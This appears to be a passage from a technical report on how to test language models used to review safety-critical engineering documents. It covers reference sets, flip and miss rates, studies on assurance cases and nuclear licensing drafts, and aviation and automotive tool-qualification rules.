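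Approved files contain few known defects, because reviewers removed the ones they noticed. To build a test set, a team may have to recover rejected drafts or plant defects, though planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones. The set should also include some cases where the right answer is "not enough evidence". The people who write and adjust the model's prompt must not see the test cases, or the team will measure how well they tuned the prompt to those cases. Public cases carry a similar risk, since the model may have been trained on them.

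Free-text answers are harder to score than verdicts. Wu and colleagues had another model grade the written hazard descriptions against the experts' versions, and they checked its grades on 180 outputs against those of certified engineers. The rank correlations were encouraging, ranging from 0.81 to 0.95, but they measure only how similarly two graders order the answers. A grader that scored every answer one point higher than the engineers did would correlate perfectly with them and still pass answers that they would fail.

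### Fixing the criteria and running the cases

The team should write down what counts as a pass before it runs anything. For example, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, tested whether eight people would reproduce the severity bands that one person had assigned to a list of threats. The researchers set a threshold in advance of 0.61 on Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement related to kappa. They applied it to the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, so that a lucky result from a small sample would be less likely to pass. They acknowledged that nobody had validated 0.61 as a cutoff for AC2 and reported other cutoffs beside it. Pairs of raters chose the same band 92.3 percent of the time, with an interval from 84.6 to 98.0 percent.

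For a model that reviews requirements, the criteria might set a maximum miss rate and a maximum false alarm rate, and require the model's flip rate to be no higher than the company's own reviewers'. Draft European rules for medicine factories (covered in a later section) would similarly require a model to do no worse than the process it replaces. The company's reviewers therefore have to take the test too. Some of them should judge a sample of the same cases twice, several weeks apart, without seeing their first answers. This takes expert time, but the company can't set the limit on the model's flip rate without it.

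The team then runs every case through the model in several ways:

1. Repeat the identical input, say five times, to see how much the verdict varies when nothing has changed.
2. Reword the case without changing its meaning.
3. Put the evidence in a different order.
4. Change a fact that ought to change the verdict.

A person has to check the reworded versions. Replacing "shall" with "should", for example, turns a requirement into a recommendation, and the model would be right to change its verdict. Repeat runs with unchanged input are the baseline for the other changes. If the verdict flips in 3 percent of cases on these runs and in 8 percent when the evidence is reordered, the order probably accounts for about 5 percentage points.

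The last kind of run detects a model that ignores the evidence. In the previous section's low-fuel example, a 600 kg threshold passed because it left the crew more than the required 30 minutes of fuel at a burn rate of 1,100 kg an hour. If the tester lowers the threshold to 500 kg, only 27 minutes remain, and a model that still accepts it has failed, even if its answers are consistent.

### Three numbers that should stay apart

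A miss is a defective case that the model accepts, and a false alarm is a sound case that it rejects. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two runs that should agree. Suppose a reference set has 60 defective requirements and 240 sound ones, and a team tests two models along with a one-line program that accepts everything:

| | Misses (of 60) | False alarms (of 240) | Correct overall | Flips after reordering (of 300) |
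|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 (10%) | 24 (10%) | 90% | 27 (9%) |
| Model B | 18 (30%) | 12 (5%) | 90% | 6 (2%) |
| Accept everything | 60 (100%) | 0 | 80% | 0 |

The two models are equally accurate overall. Model B is steadier and raises fewer false alarms, but it lets through three times as many defects. If an engineer checks every rejection, the false alarms take some time, but nobody may recheck the defects that the model accepted. Model A is therefore the better choice for that use, even though its verdicts flip more often.

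Measures can diverge in the same way on real results. Wu and colleagues ran nine models on the ISO 26262 cases. When experts had rated an event A, B or C, the models gave it QM, the lowest level, 14.9 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 41.0 percent of the time when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning first. Yet the reasoning prompt increased the share of exactly correct levels for at least six of the nine models, probably because so many of the correct answers were QM. A team that tracked only accuracy would therefore have preferred the reasoning prompt for most of the models.

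A reported flip rate also needs a definition. If a model accepts a case nine times out of ten, two runs will disagree 18 percent of the time, but five runs will include at least one disagreement 41 percent of the time. The same model will therefore look more than twice as unsteady if the flip rate counts any disagreement in five runs instead of comparing runs in pairs.

### How many cases are enough?

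Even if a team sees no flips, the true flip rate could be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small rates, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no flips in 300 cases, the upper bound is about 1 percent. To lower it to 0.1 percent, the team would need about 3,000 cases without a flip.

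The same rule applies to misses, except that n is the number of defective cases. A model that catches all 60 defects in the set above could still miss up to about 5 percent of defects, even though the set has 300 cases in total. A company may not have 300 defective cases, in which case it should report the looser bound instead of the total number of cases.

Repeated runs don't count as extra cases. Running 30 cases ten times each gives 300 results but samples only 30 situations. If no case flips, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the chance that a new case will flip near 10 percent. Thirty requirements copied from one template may amount to far fewer than 30 independent cases. The bound also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones, which may not hold for a new aircraft programme or a new supplier's style of document.

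One flip in 300 cases raises the upper bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, so the result is still usable. A team that finds a flip should investigate and report it. If the team changes the prompt to remove the flip and reruns the same 300 cases, a clean result no longer supports the 1 percent bound, because the team has adjusted the prompt to fit those cases.

### Exact repeats can mislead

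Suppose the file for the low-fuel alert contains two burn rates, 1,100 kg an hour in cruise and 1,500 kg an hour in climb, and the model uses whichever comes first. If the cruise rate comes first, the model accepts the 600 kg threshold. Ten runs on the same file would all give that answer, which would look like proof of reliability.

As in the first section's valve example, the verdict reverses when an engineer changes the order. With the climb figure first, the model rejects the threshold, again with ten exact repeats. The repeats could not have revealed this dependence on order, because each set kept the order fixed.

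Removing the climb figure would make the model consistently accept the threshold, regardless of order or wording. It would be wrong every time, because the crew may need the alert during a climb. Only comparing the runs with a correct answer that somebody settled independently could reveal this error.

Exact repeats are still useful because they let an auditor confirm that a stored output came from the stored input, and they make faults much easier to track down. But a team with limited testing time will learn more from one reordered run than from ten identical ones. A later section explains why models sometimes give different outputs even with the same input and every setting fixed.

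### Voting and shared mistakes

One remedy for a model whose verdicts vary between runs is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. If each of five runs is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least three will be right in about 94 percent of cases. This is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five correct runs (20.48 + 40.96 + 32.77 = 94.21 percent).

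Errors are independent only if a failure in one run does not make failure in the next more likely. Five runs of one model on one file share training, prompt and evidence, so they may fail on the same cases. If all five fail on the same 20 percent of cases, a majority vote is right 80 percent of the time, which is no better than a single run.

Most models will fall somewhere between. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time on 80 ordinary cases and 20 percent of the time on 20 hard ones, for an average of 80 percent. Taking a majority vote over five runs reinforces the answer the model already tends to give, so accuracy rises to nearly 100 percent on the ordinary cases but falls to about 6 percent on the hard ones. Overall accuracy barely changes, rising from 80 to 81 percent.

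Voting reduces flips, which can be useful, but it also makes a wrong verdict look better supported. A more careful use of five runs is to send the case to a person when the vote splits three to two, as the software would with a "don't know" from a code checker. That won't catch errors on which all five runs agree, so people still need to check a sample of the unanimous cases.

One way to seek a more independent opinion is to ask a different model. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to list objections to the claims in a project's safety argument. The lists overlapped but differed in detail and scope, and Bloomfield found the second opinion useful. Neither model found the objection that Bloomfield considered most important, though they found the general class it belonged to.

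Bloomfield also tried to estimate how many objections both models had missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. When Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers examined the European airspace proposal, they found 10 and 8 faults, with 4 in common, so the estimate is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 faults. They found 14 between them, which leaves about six. For the two models, the method gave an estimate of about 70 objections, from a list of 40. Bloomfield calls the figures speculative and warns that similar training data undermine the independence that the method needs. If both models tend to notice the same things, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low.

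A reference set gives a more direct check of whether two models' errors are independent. Suppose each model misses 20 of 200 defective cases. If their errors were independent, they would have about two misses in common. If they have 15 in common, the second model catches only five of the 20 cases that the first missed.

People also share blind spots, as the two hospital teams did with omitted doses. But a company's reviewers usually differ in training and experience, and their habits go with them when they leave. If a company uses one model for every file, the same blind spots affect every review. The model can have a lower flip rate than the staff and still leave the company worse off, if the staff's errors were scattered and the model's all fall on one type of defect. The company can check for this by sorting the misses by type of defect.

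### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much inconsistency an average score can hide. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try and, given several tries, could solve every family. But when they got credit only for being right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4.

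Some of that fall occurs because small error rates compound. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four answers in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time. Likewise, in a review of hundreds of requirements, even a small error rate on each one makes a mistake in the finished report likely. A buyer therefore can't judge from a supplier's single accuracy figure whether a model is dependable, and should ask for results from repeated and varied runs.

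The 86 percent does not measure how often models would be consistent in specialist review. The exam includes a family of questions only if at least one of five models failed the original question in at least one of four tries, so the set leans towards questions that models find hard. But each question is short and has a definite answer, while a reviewer may have to weigh hundreds of pages of conflicting evidence. The exam also leaves out agents and external tools. Either kind of task could be harder for a given model, and only a test on the specialist's own cases can show which is.

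The figures will also date quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by the leading models over the previous six months. It also reports that visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning time helped much less on visual tasks than on text. Much of the evidence in a certification file consists of wiring diagrams, plotted test results and scanned pages, so a reference set made only of typed requirements would not test whether the model can read such evidence.

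## How well models perform these reviews

Counting a model's misses and false alarms requires cases with established correct answers. Wu and colleagues had 3,000 such cases for the hazard ratings described in the previous section. Researchers who tested models on safety arguments and nuclear documents mostly had few or none, so they often asked experts whether the output looked good. That is a weaker test, because a clear, detailed review can still miss the most important fault.

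### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a safety case or a similar argument about another property, such as security or reliability. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top claim might be that an infusion pump is safe. Narrower claims support it, such as that the pump won't deliver too much of a drug, and every branch should end in evidence such as a test report.

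Yu and colleagues had four models review cases of this kind against the four criteria in the GSN standard, which are ordered from easiest to hardest. The last column below gives the range of the models' average usefulness scores, on a scale from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful). It covers the two most detailed of the three prompts the researchers tried.

| Criterion | What the reviewer asks | Usefulness |
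|---|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | Does each claim connect to its evidence? | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| Well-formedness | Are there structural errors, such as circular arguments or claims with no support? | 1.55 to 3.5 |
| Expressive sufficiency | Is the argument complete and unambiguous as written? | 2.9 to 3.95 |
| Criticism and defeat | Is the evidence convincing, and what objections could defeat the claim? | 2.7 to 3.55 |

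The researchers formalised the criteria by giving the models a fixed notation for their answers. A model had to report a fault as Issue(label, text), explain it as Description(issue number, label, explanation) and propose a repair as Suggest(issue number, label, repair). Another form, Defeaters, recorded an objection and the claim it attacked. The notation makes reviews easy to sort and compare, but it standardises only how a model reports a fault. It doesn't define when evidence is convincing, so the hardest criterion is still as open to interpretation as it was in English.

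The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The four cases concerned an infusion pump, a messaging server, a car's lane management system and part of Baidu's self-driving software, and each had between 24 and 76 elements. Each model reviewed each case against each criterion five times with each of three prompts, for a total of 960 reviews. The first prompt described the criterion, the second added the notation and step-by-step instructions, and the third also included an example of a review by a person.

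Two of the researchers agreed on rating guidelines, and one then rated all 960 reviews for informativeness, usefulness and coherence (mostly the absence of invented content). On a scale where lower is better, the models' averages across the three measures ranged from 2.92 to 3.59 with the plainest prompt and from 1.95 to 2.53 with the fullest. DeepSeek-R1 did best. Some of the improvement may come from layout, since a numbered issue with a fix beside it looks more informative than the same point in a paragraph.

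The reviews were most useful on well-formedness, the criterion closest to a rule check. The infusion pump case used five labels for more than one claim each. The models consistently found at least half of these duplicates, and GPT-4.1 listed all five in one run, but they couldn't dependably find them all. A short script would find every duplicate every time. The duplicates also caused a worse error. Two claims shared the label G3, one about delivering too much of the drug and one about delivering too little. Only the first lacked evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did.

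On expressive sufficiency, the models often raised objections about documents that a case cited but the researchers hadn't supplied. An engineer who had those documents would dismiss the objections. The problem is partly a fault of the experiment, and a model with access to the whole file might do much better.

The models also scored the cases themselves, from 1 for a perfect case to 5 for a totally flawed one. They agreed about as often as chance would produce, with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15, although their average scores fell between 2.5 and 3.75. Kappa may understate the agreement a little, because it treats near misses as disagreements and the scores bunched around 3 on only four cases. Even so, the agreement is too weak to treat one model's overall score as a verdict on a safety case.

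Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but not replace them. Their experiment can't show how much the models help, because they had no reference list of the real faults and so couldn't calculate how many each model missed.

### NASA's objections and the replies

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed the evidence for using language models on assurance cases. They found 14 works, eight of which tested whether the idea worked, and concluded that none of this work had shown that it did.

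Four of the works tested a model on the notation, for example by asking what elements a goal structure contains. The answers are in manuals that anyone can read online, and a model can answer these questions correctly without being able to judge an argument written in the notation.

Six works compared a model's output with human-written material. One group asked a model for "defeaters", objections that would undermine a claim, for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. The group reported that the model completely identified more than half of the known defeaters. *CoDefeater*, from 2024, was an early proposal to use models for this task. Graydon and Lehman point out that the published examples were older than the models' training data, so a model might have been repeating what it had already seen. The examples were also small academic ones that left out most of what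 aircraft standards require. Nobody knows the right number of defeaters for an argument, so it is hard to say what counts as a high score.

Other studies compared models or prompts with one another. This can show which is best, but the best may still be too poor to use.

The second half of their argument would apply even to a much better model. When a model writes the objections, the engineer's job changes from finding faults to checking somebody else's list, and there is little evidence about how well people do that. A later section covers reviewers who trust a model too much. Graydon and Lehman also doubt that a model would save much work. Most of the work in an assurance case is thinking, and if engineers still have to do all of it, the model saves them only some typing. They add that it may be better to compare the model with a printed checklist of common defeaters than with an unaided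 person, because the checklist might help just as much and cost almost nothing.

Advocates point to the limits of human review. Yu and colleagues note that preparing and reviewing a large case by hand can take months, and that reviewers who struggle to find the argument in hundreds of pages may end up commenting on its presentation. Human reviewers also miss many faults. The two experts in the previous section who read the same air traffic safety case found 29 faults between them, with only four in common. Advocates therefore argue that a model can be useful without finding everything, because the case improves if the model raises even one valid objection that the engineer missed. Bloomfield found a model's list useful in this way.

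Graydon and Lehman anticipate this reply. They argue that the fact that people make mistakes doesn't show that a model will reduce them, because engineers must spend time dismissing each false objection and may look less hard for faults if they expect the model to find them. Neither side has tested its prediction about engineers and models working together.

Another reply is that the surveyed works used models that are now obsolete. This has some force against one part of the NASA argument. Graydon and Lehman describe model output as "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for text produced without regard for the truth, and infer that models will struggle with unusual cases. But how a text was produced doesn't determine how often it is right, and newer models handle many unusual cases that older ones could not. Newer models don't supply the missing evidence, though, because nobody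 can interpret a model's result on a test with no settled answers, however strong the model is.

Yu and colleagues published their experiment six months after the survey, and it addresses few of the objections. They repeated every run and included a fairly recent case to reduce the risk that the models had seen it in training. But the cases were again small and already published, and the main result was one person's ratings. Yu and colleagues also mention Diemert and colleagues, who propose weighing the risks and benefits of each use separately. That seems sensible, because asking a model for extra objections after an engineer has finished is much safer than asking it to approve a case.

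An experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would plant faults in a full-size assurance case and randomly assign engineers to review it alone, with a checklist or with a model. They would count the faults each group found, the false objections it raised and the hours it took.

### Finding facts in nuclear documents

Idaho National Laboratory has tested models on the paperwork for power uprates, in which a nuclear plant operator asks the NRC for permission to run a reactor at higher power. These tests are easier to interpret because the questions had definite answers.

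The 100 percent accuracy that Mapes and colleagues reported, mentioned in an earlier section, came from one of the five OpenAI-based systems they tested. They asked each system for the peak design pressure of the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident, at six plants or units. An expert had looked up the answers. OpenAI's o3-mini-high with its "deep research" feature got all six right and took about eight minutes per question. A second deep research system got four right, and the other three systems got two each. When the researchers added "in psig" (the unit of pressure) to the question about the Braidwood plant, the best system gave wrong answers.

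Even without that reversal, six questions is a very small sample. By the calculation behind the previous section's rule of three, a system that answers all six correctly could still have a true error rate of up to about 39 percent.

For a larger test, one model wrote 450 questions from facts it extracted from a 150-page uprate application, three per page. Other models answered them, and another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 by how close it was to the original fact. The laboratory's own assistant, based on GPT-4o, averaged 58.7, while a program that repeated the question averaged 5. Giving the assistant passages from a document search lowered its average to 52.7 with one search method and 46.3 with another, although the same searches helped a much smaller model. The scores measure closeness, so an average of 58.7 doesn't mean that 59 percent of the answers were right. The questions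 could also be unfair. One was about which standard a flow meter's uncertainty calculation followed, but it didn't name the plant.

The most instructive part of the work took a single sentence from an application, which states that a spray system keeps the containment below its design pressure of 54 psig in two kinds of accident. The researchers tried to get a small model with document search to reproduce the facts in it, and they found four kinds of failure:

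- The search returned the wrong document, and the model answered that it didn't know.
- The model gave the right pressure but cited a table that doesn't contain it, because the plant's own safety report wrongly refers readers to that table.
- The search returned irrelevant text, and the model answered correctly from its training without any support in the documents.
- The model expanded MSLB, which stands for main steam-line break, as "Minor Stationary Leak".

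Three of the four answers contained the right fact or conclusion, so a test that graded only the fact or conclusion would have passed them. An auditor couldn't accept any of them as written, because one has a false citation, one has no source and one describes an accident that never happened. Tests of models for certification work should therefore grade the cited evidence as well as the answer.

The search can also work well. In another test, the system had to find a design temperature and pressure for the Byron and Braidwood plants in 10,530 pages. Only one of the combinations of model and search method that the researchers tried succeeded. The search picked ten pages, and the laboratory's assistant found both values and identified the page they were on.

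### Drafting safety documents

Drafting a safety analysis, like reviewing one, requires deciding what is true and what matters, so the errors in a model's draft show how it handles the same evidence. Mapes and colleagues asked the laboratory's assistant to draft the section on control rod drive mechanisms for the Farley plant's uprate application, with other plants' applications as examples. An expert found the wording mostly acceptable, but the draft stated that updated earthquake and accident loads were within their limits when nobody had calculated them. It also gave the coolant temperature as 554.2°F instead of 541.1°F. With document search added, the next draft had another wrong temperature, the wrong edition of the engineering code and a new claim that a review had taken place.

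The invented review is a worse error than the wrong temperature, which a reader can check against the plant's documents. Applications from other plants normally report that engineers reviewed the loads, so the invented sentence looks normal, and readers can tell it is false only if they know what work the company did.

The researchers also scored whole drafts with cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are. Supplying sections from other applications as examples raised the assistant's average score from 0.264 to 0.392. But a wrong number barely changes the score, and real applications from other plants also scored well against Farley's, so a high score shows only that a draft reads like an application for some plant.

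*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project at the laboratory. The team used a Microsoft tool running GPT-4o to draft the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a test facility housing a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The model was nearly two years old, but the government cloud they had to use hosted nothing newer than the GPT-4 series. Such restrictions may be common in regulated industries, so results from the latest public models may not apply to the models companies are allowed to run.

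Nuclear safety analysts then commented on the chapter. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which are used in other kinds of reactor, and gave a power of 600 megawatts for a facility that can host at most 20 megawatts. Some sections described what they should cover but left out the content itself, and the text included messages between the tool's agents. The tool couldn't read tables or images in the source documents, and its feature for checking consistency across a whole document wasn't working.

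The analysts still estimated that the draft would save about half the time needed to write the document by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues later refer to a "demonstrated" reduction, but nobody timed the work with or without the draft. The estimate may well be right, but an expert's guess about time saved is weak evidence, particularly before anyone has measured how long the draft takes to correct.

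The researchers also compared one section of the chapter with versions from two newer models, scoring each version from 1 to 5 on four measures. The Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 on all four. The Microsoft draft gave the building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second instead of 5,500, while both newer models gave the correct figure.

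Work that gets full marks can still raise questions for a reviewer. The passage that illustrates Claude's top score for technical detail describes a protection system with "2-out-of-4" voting, in which any two of four channels can shut down the reactor. It then names only three channels, A, B and C. A safety reviewer should ask why the fourth is missing, although it may appear elsewhere or the source documents may be inconsistent.

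*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a larger-scale use of AI by the Department of Energy. A tool from the company Everstar turned preliminary safety documents into a 208-page chapter of an NRC licence application in about a day. The department estimates that a team would need four to six weeks. The tool had to cite its sources and ran its own quality checks. The only outside check reported was by one expert, who called the result consistent with a "Revision 0" document, meaning a first draft. Without a count of errors, nobody can tell how long experts would need to correct the draft, so the tool's time cannot yet be compared with the team's.

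The one weakness the department reported was that the tool sometimes confused a safety limit with an operating range. For example, if a system normally runs at 60 to 64 bar and must never exceed 70, a draft might give the operating range as 60 to 70 bar. Both numbers appear in the source documents and the draft can cite a page for each, so checking the citations wouldn't reveal the mistake. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) had already criticised plans to use generative AI in nuclear licensing for oversimplifying the work.

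### A disputed error in nuclear screening

Nuclearn, which Fox heads, sells software for section 50.59 reviews. Its agents make more than 80 model calls for one applicability determination, the first of the three steps. Each call gets a narrow task, such as finding the relevant licence conditions, and one agent is assigned to challenge the analysis.

Splitting the work makes each task easier but adds chances to fail. If 80 calls were each right 99 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all 80 would be right only 45 percent of the time. Many errors won't affect the conclusion, and the challenging agent may catch others, so the final answer could be right much more often, but Fox gives no accuracy figures to show whether it is. The company rates its software as ready to use for the first two steps. For the full evaluation, it answers "maybe" on technical rigour but "definitely"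 on whether the software speeds up an engineer's research.

To show that an ordinary chatbot isn't good enough, Fox describes asking Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, to screen a case in which a plant had skipped a turbine valve test. The model listed four screening questions, but Fox says the industry guidance, NEI 96-07, has only two. Fox adds that the model's questions were the wrong ones and that it confused screening with applicability.

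The guidance doesn't bear most of this out. In the NEI's final draft of February 2000, the screening chapter does have two main questions. The first is whether the activity changes the facility or procedures described in the plant's safety report, and the second is whether it is a test or experiment that the report doesn't describe. But the draft divides the first question into changes to the facility, changes to procedures and changes to methods of evaluation. That makes four topics, and the model's four questions match them in order. All four come from the screening chapter, not the one on applicability. (The NRC endorsed a revised version dated November 2000, so anyone building a formal test should check the wording there.)

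Fox is right that there are two main questions, and a plant whose form has two boxes would need two answers. The model may also have answered its questions badly. But a test that marked the questions as wrong would have counted a largely correct answer as a failure, and a product designed to fix that "error" would have scored better for no good reason. Buyers should ask a vendor who settled the reference answers, and should look up a few.

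### Which reviews have evidence behind them

The evidence is best for hazard rating, because Wu and colleagues could compare the models' answers with settled ones, though all their cases concerned one malfunction. There is some evidence for finding facts in technical documents, from small tests on older models, and a person can confirm each answer by opening the cited page. A company could reasonably start with fact-finding.

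For assurance cases, a reader found many of the models' comments informative and some useful. This evidence supports using a model to suggest objections, but not relying on it to find them all. The nuclear licence chapters and the automated section 50.59 determinations demonstrate that software can produce a complete document of the right kind. They do not establish how often its conclusions are correct.

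None of these experiments tested models on reviewing software requirements or on the MISRA C cases that a code checker can't decide. A company that wants to use a model for either task should test it on its own reference set, because accuracy figures for hazard ratings or reactor pressures don't apply to these tasks. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) offers nuclear companies a structured framework for planning such evaluations.

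## Deciding what the model may do and how much assurance it needs

A company that has tested a model still has to decide what to use it for. A 10 percent miss rate may be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, depending mostly on whether anyone would notice the mistakes.

### Five roles

The table lists the roles a model can take in a review, from the least reliance on it to the most.

| Role | What the person still does | Error that would go unnoticed |
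|---|---|---|
| Finding passages | Reads the passages and draws the conclusion | A relevant passage that the search didn't return |
| Drafting | Checks the text and signs it | A plausible false statement, or a missing topic |
| Giving a second opinion | Reaches a conclusion, then reads the model's | A fault that both of them missed |
| Filtering | Reads only what the model passes on | Any fault in the items it held back |
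| Deciding | Looks at a sample, or at nothing | Any wrong verdict, until something fails later |

A model's role can change without anyone changing the procedure. A search tool that picks ten pages out of 10,000 acts as a filter if the engineer never opens the rest. A second opinion that the engineer reads before forming a view works more like a draft, and a draft that people approve without checking is in effect a decision.

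A consultant describes such a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company's tool read reports of manufacturing problems and proposed a risk class for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then sorted the results by site and found that one site's reports had always been rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this one did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile" and scored events too low when those words were absent, including some that should have been rated high risk.

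Officially, people made all of those decisions, but they saw one report at a time, and the error was visible only across several months of reports. A company that uses a model to propose verdicts should therefore regularly compare the verdicts by site, supplier and type of case, even if a person approves each one.

### Tool qualification for aircraft software

Aviation had a rule for relying on tools long before language models. Under DO-178C, a tool must be qualified if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, unless someone verifies its output as the standard specifies. Qualification should give at least as much confidence as the process that the tool replaces. A companion document, DO-330, sets out the work needed to qualify a tool.

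1. State the use. The team names the process that the tool affects and what people will stop doing because of it.
2. Choose the criterion. Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as a code generator, because it could insert an error. Criterion 3 covers a tool that could only fail to detect an error, such as a checker for coding rules. Criterion 2 covers a checking tool whose results the team also uses to justify cutting some other process. An example is a code analyser that replaces part of the code review and also excuses the team from certain tests.
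3. Look up the tool qualification level (TQL) in the table below.
4. Write the tool's operational requirements, which cover its inputs, its outputs, the environment it runs in and what it has to detect.
5. Test the tool against those requirements in that environment. At TQL-5 the team needs no evidence about how the developer built the tool. From TQL-4 upwards it does, and TQL-1 is about as demanding as the rules for Level A software.
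6. Put the tool under version control, give the authority the evidence, and reassess the tool whenever it or its use changes.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The authority accepts a tool for a stated use on a particular project, so a vendor can't sell a tool that is qualified for every use and project. Vendors often sell kits of test cases and documents instead, and the buyer runs the tests.

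A model that only reviews documents would fall under criterion 2 or 3. TQL-5 looks achievable for a company that rents a commercial model, since it doesn't require the developer's records. TQL-4 is much harder because it requires records of how the developer specified, designed and tested the model, which the company is unlikely to get.

Even at TQL-5, the operational requirements are a problem. "The tool shall report every function that calls itself directly" is easy to test, but testing "The tool shall report every ambiguous requirement" takes a definition of ambiguity and a reference set, and a model that finds 90 percent of the ambiguous requirements fails. The company could write "at least 90 percent" instead, but it would then have to persuade the authority to accept a known miss rate in place of a review. Human reviewers also miss things, but DO-178C doesn't require anyone to measure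 how often.

### Commenting on requirements or choosing them

Suppose a project has 1,000 requirements, of which 50 are defective. When its engineers review every requirement, they find 80 percent of the defects and miss ten. The project also has a model that detects 90 percent of defects.

In one arrangement, the model comments on every requirement and the engineers still review all 1,000 in full. A defect survives only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, one of the 50 defects survives. At most five can survive, because the model misses only five. The model needs no qualification in this arrangement, since the engineers do everything they did before. These figures assume that the engineers accept the model's valid comments and read as carefully as they would without it, which a later section examines.

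In the other arrangement, the model picks 300 requirements and the engineers read only those. The 300 include 45 of the defects, and the engineers find 80 percent of them, or 36. Fourteen defects survive, five in requirements that nobody read and nine that the engineers overlooked. Using the model this way therefore raises the number of surviving defects from ten to 14, whereas the first arrangement cut it to five or fewer.

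At ten minutes per requirement, the shorter review takes 50 hours instead of about 167. The engineers could spend 20 minutes on each selected requirement and still finish in 100 hours. To get back to ten surviving defects, they would have to find 40 of the 45, or 89 percent. The extra time might be enough, but the company would have to test that.

This second arrangement eliminates the review of 700 requirements, so the model needs qualification. If the project claims that the model itself carries out the required review, criterion 3 applies. Criterion 2 applies if the model checks only for unclear wording and the team uses a clean result to justify skipping other checks, such as whether the requirement is accurate or agrees with the system requirements. For Level A or B software, criterion 2 requires TQL-4.

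As a safeguard, engineers can read a random sample of what the model held back. If they read 70 of the 700, there is about a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that the sample includes none of the five defects. If the model had missed 25 defects, that chance would be only 7 percent. A sample of this size can therefore expose a model that is failing badly, but finding no defects in it is weak evidence that the model is good.

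Having the model sort the requirements is often better than having it select them. The engineers still read all 1,000, but they start with the most doubtful ones, before they get tired.

### The equivalent for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the car standard, asks two questions about a tool. The first concerns tool impact (TI). A tool is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The second concerns tool error detection (TD), which is how likely the company is to prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. Confidence that it will do so is high at TD1 and medium at TD2, and TD3 covers everything else. The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

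| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For tools at TCL2 and TCL3, the standard lists four qualification methods: evidence from past use, an assessment of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool, and development to a safety standard. For TCL3 tools used on the most safety-critical parts, it recommends the last two more strongly.

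The commenting model would be at TCL1, because engineers who review every requirement in full should catch what it misses. With the selecting model, a defective requirement may go unread, and later testing is a weak safeguard because engineers write the tests from the requirements. If a requirement gives the wrong threshold, the test will check for that threshold and the software will pass. Unless the company has some other way to catch such errors, the selecting model belongs in TD3 and therefore TCL3.

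### Having a trusted checker verify the model's proposal

Both standards let a company avoid qualifying the model if something trustworthy verifies every output, because the company then doesn't have to rely on the model. DO-330 discusses using a qualified tool to verify an unqualified one. The CompCert compiler uses a similar design when it assigns a program's variables to the processor's registers. An unproven routine proposes the assignment, and a small program that CompCert's developers have proved correct accepts or rejects it.

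A language model can take the place of the unproven routine. Suppose engineers want to prove that software meets the earlier requirement for the low-fuel caution. Someone translates the requirement into a formal statement. A slightly simplified version, with fuel in kilograms and time in seconds, is that for every time *t*, if fuel was below 600 at every moment from *t* − 2 to *t*, the caution is on at some moment between *t* and *t* + 1. The model then writes a proof that the software satisfies the statement, and a proof checker tests each step. If any step is invalid, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. The model can take any number of attempts, and two runs can produce different proofs, because all proofs that pass are equally acceptable.

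The team then has to trust the checker, the mathematical description of the software and the formal statement. Some proof languages let an author assume a fact without proving it, so a script should also reject any proof that relies on an assumption outside an approved list.

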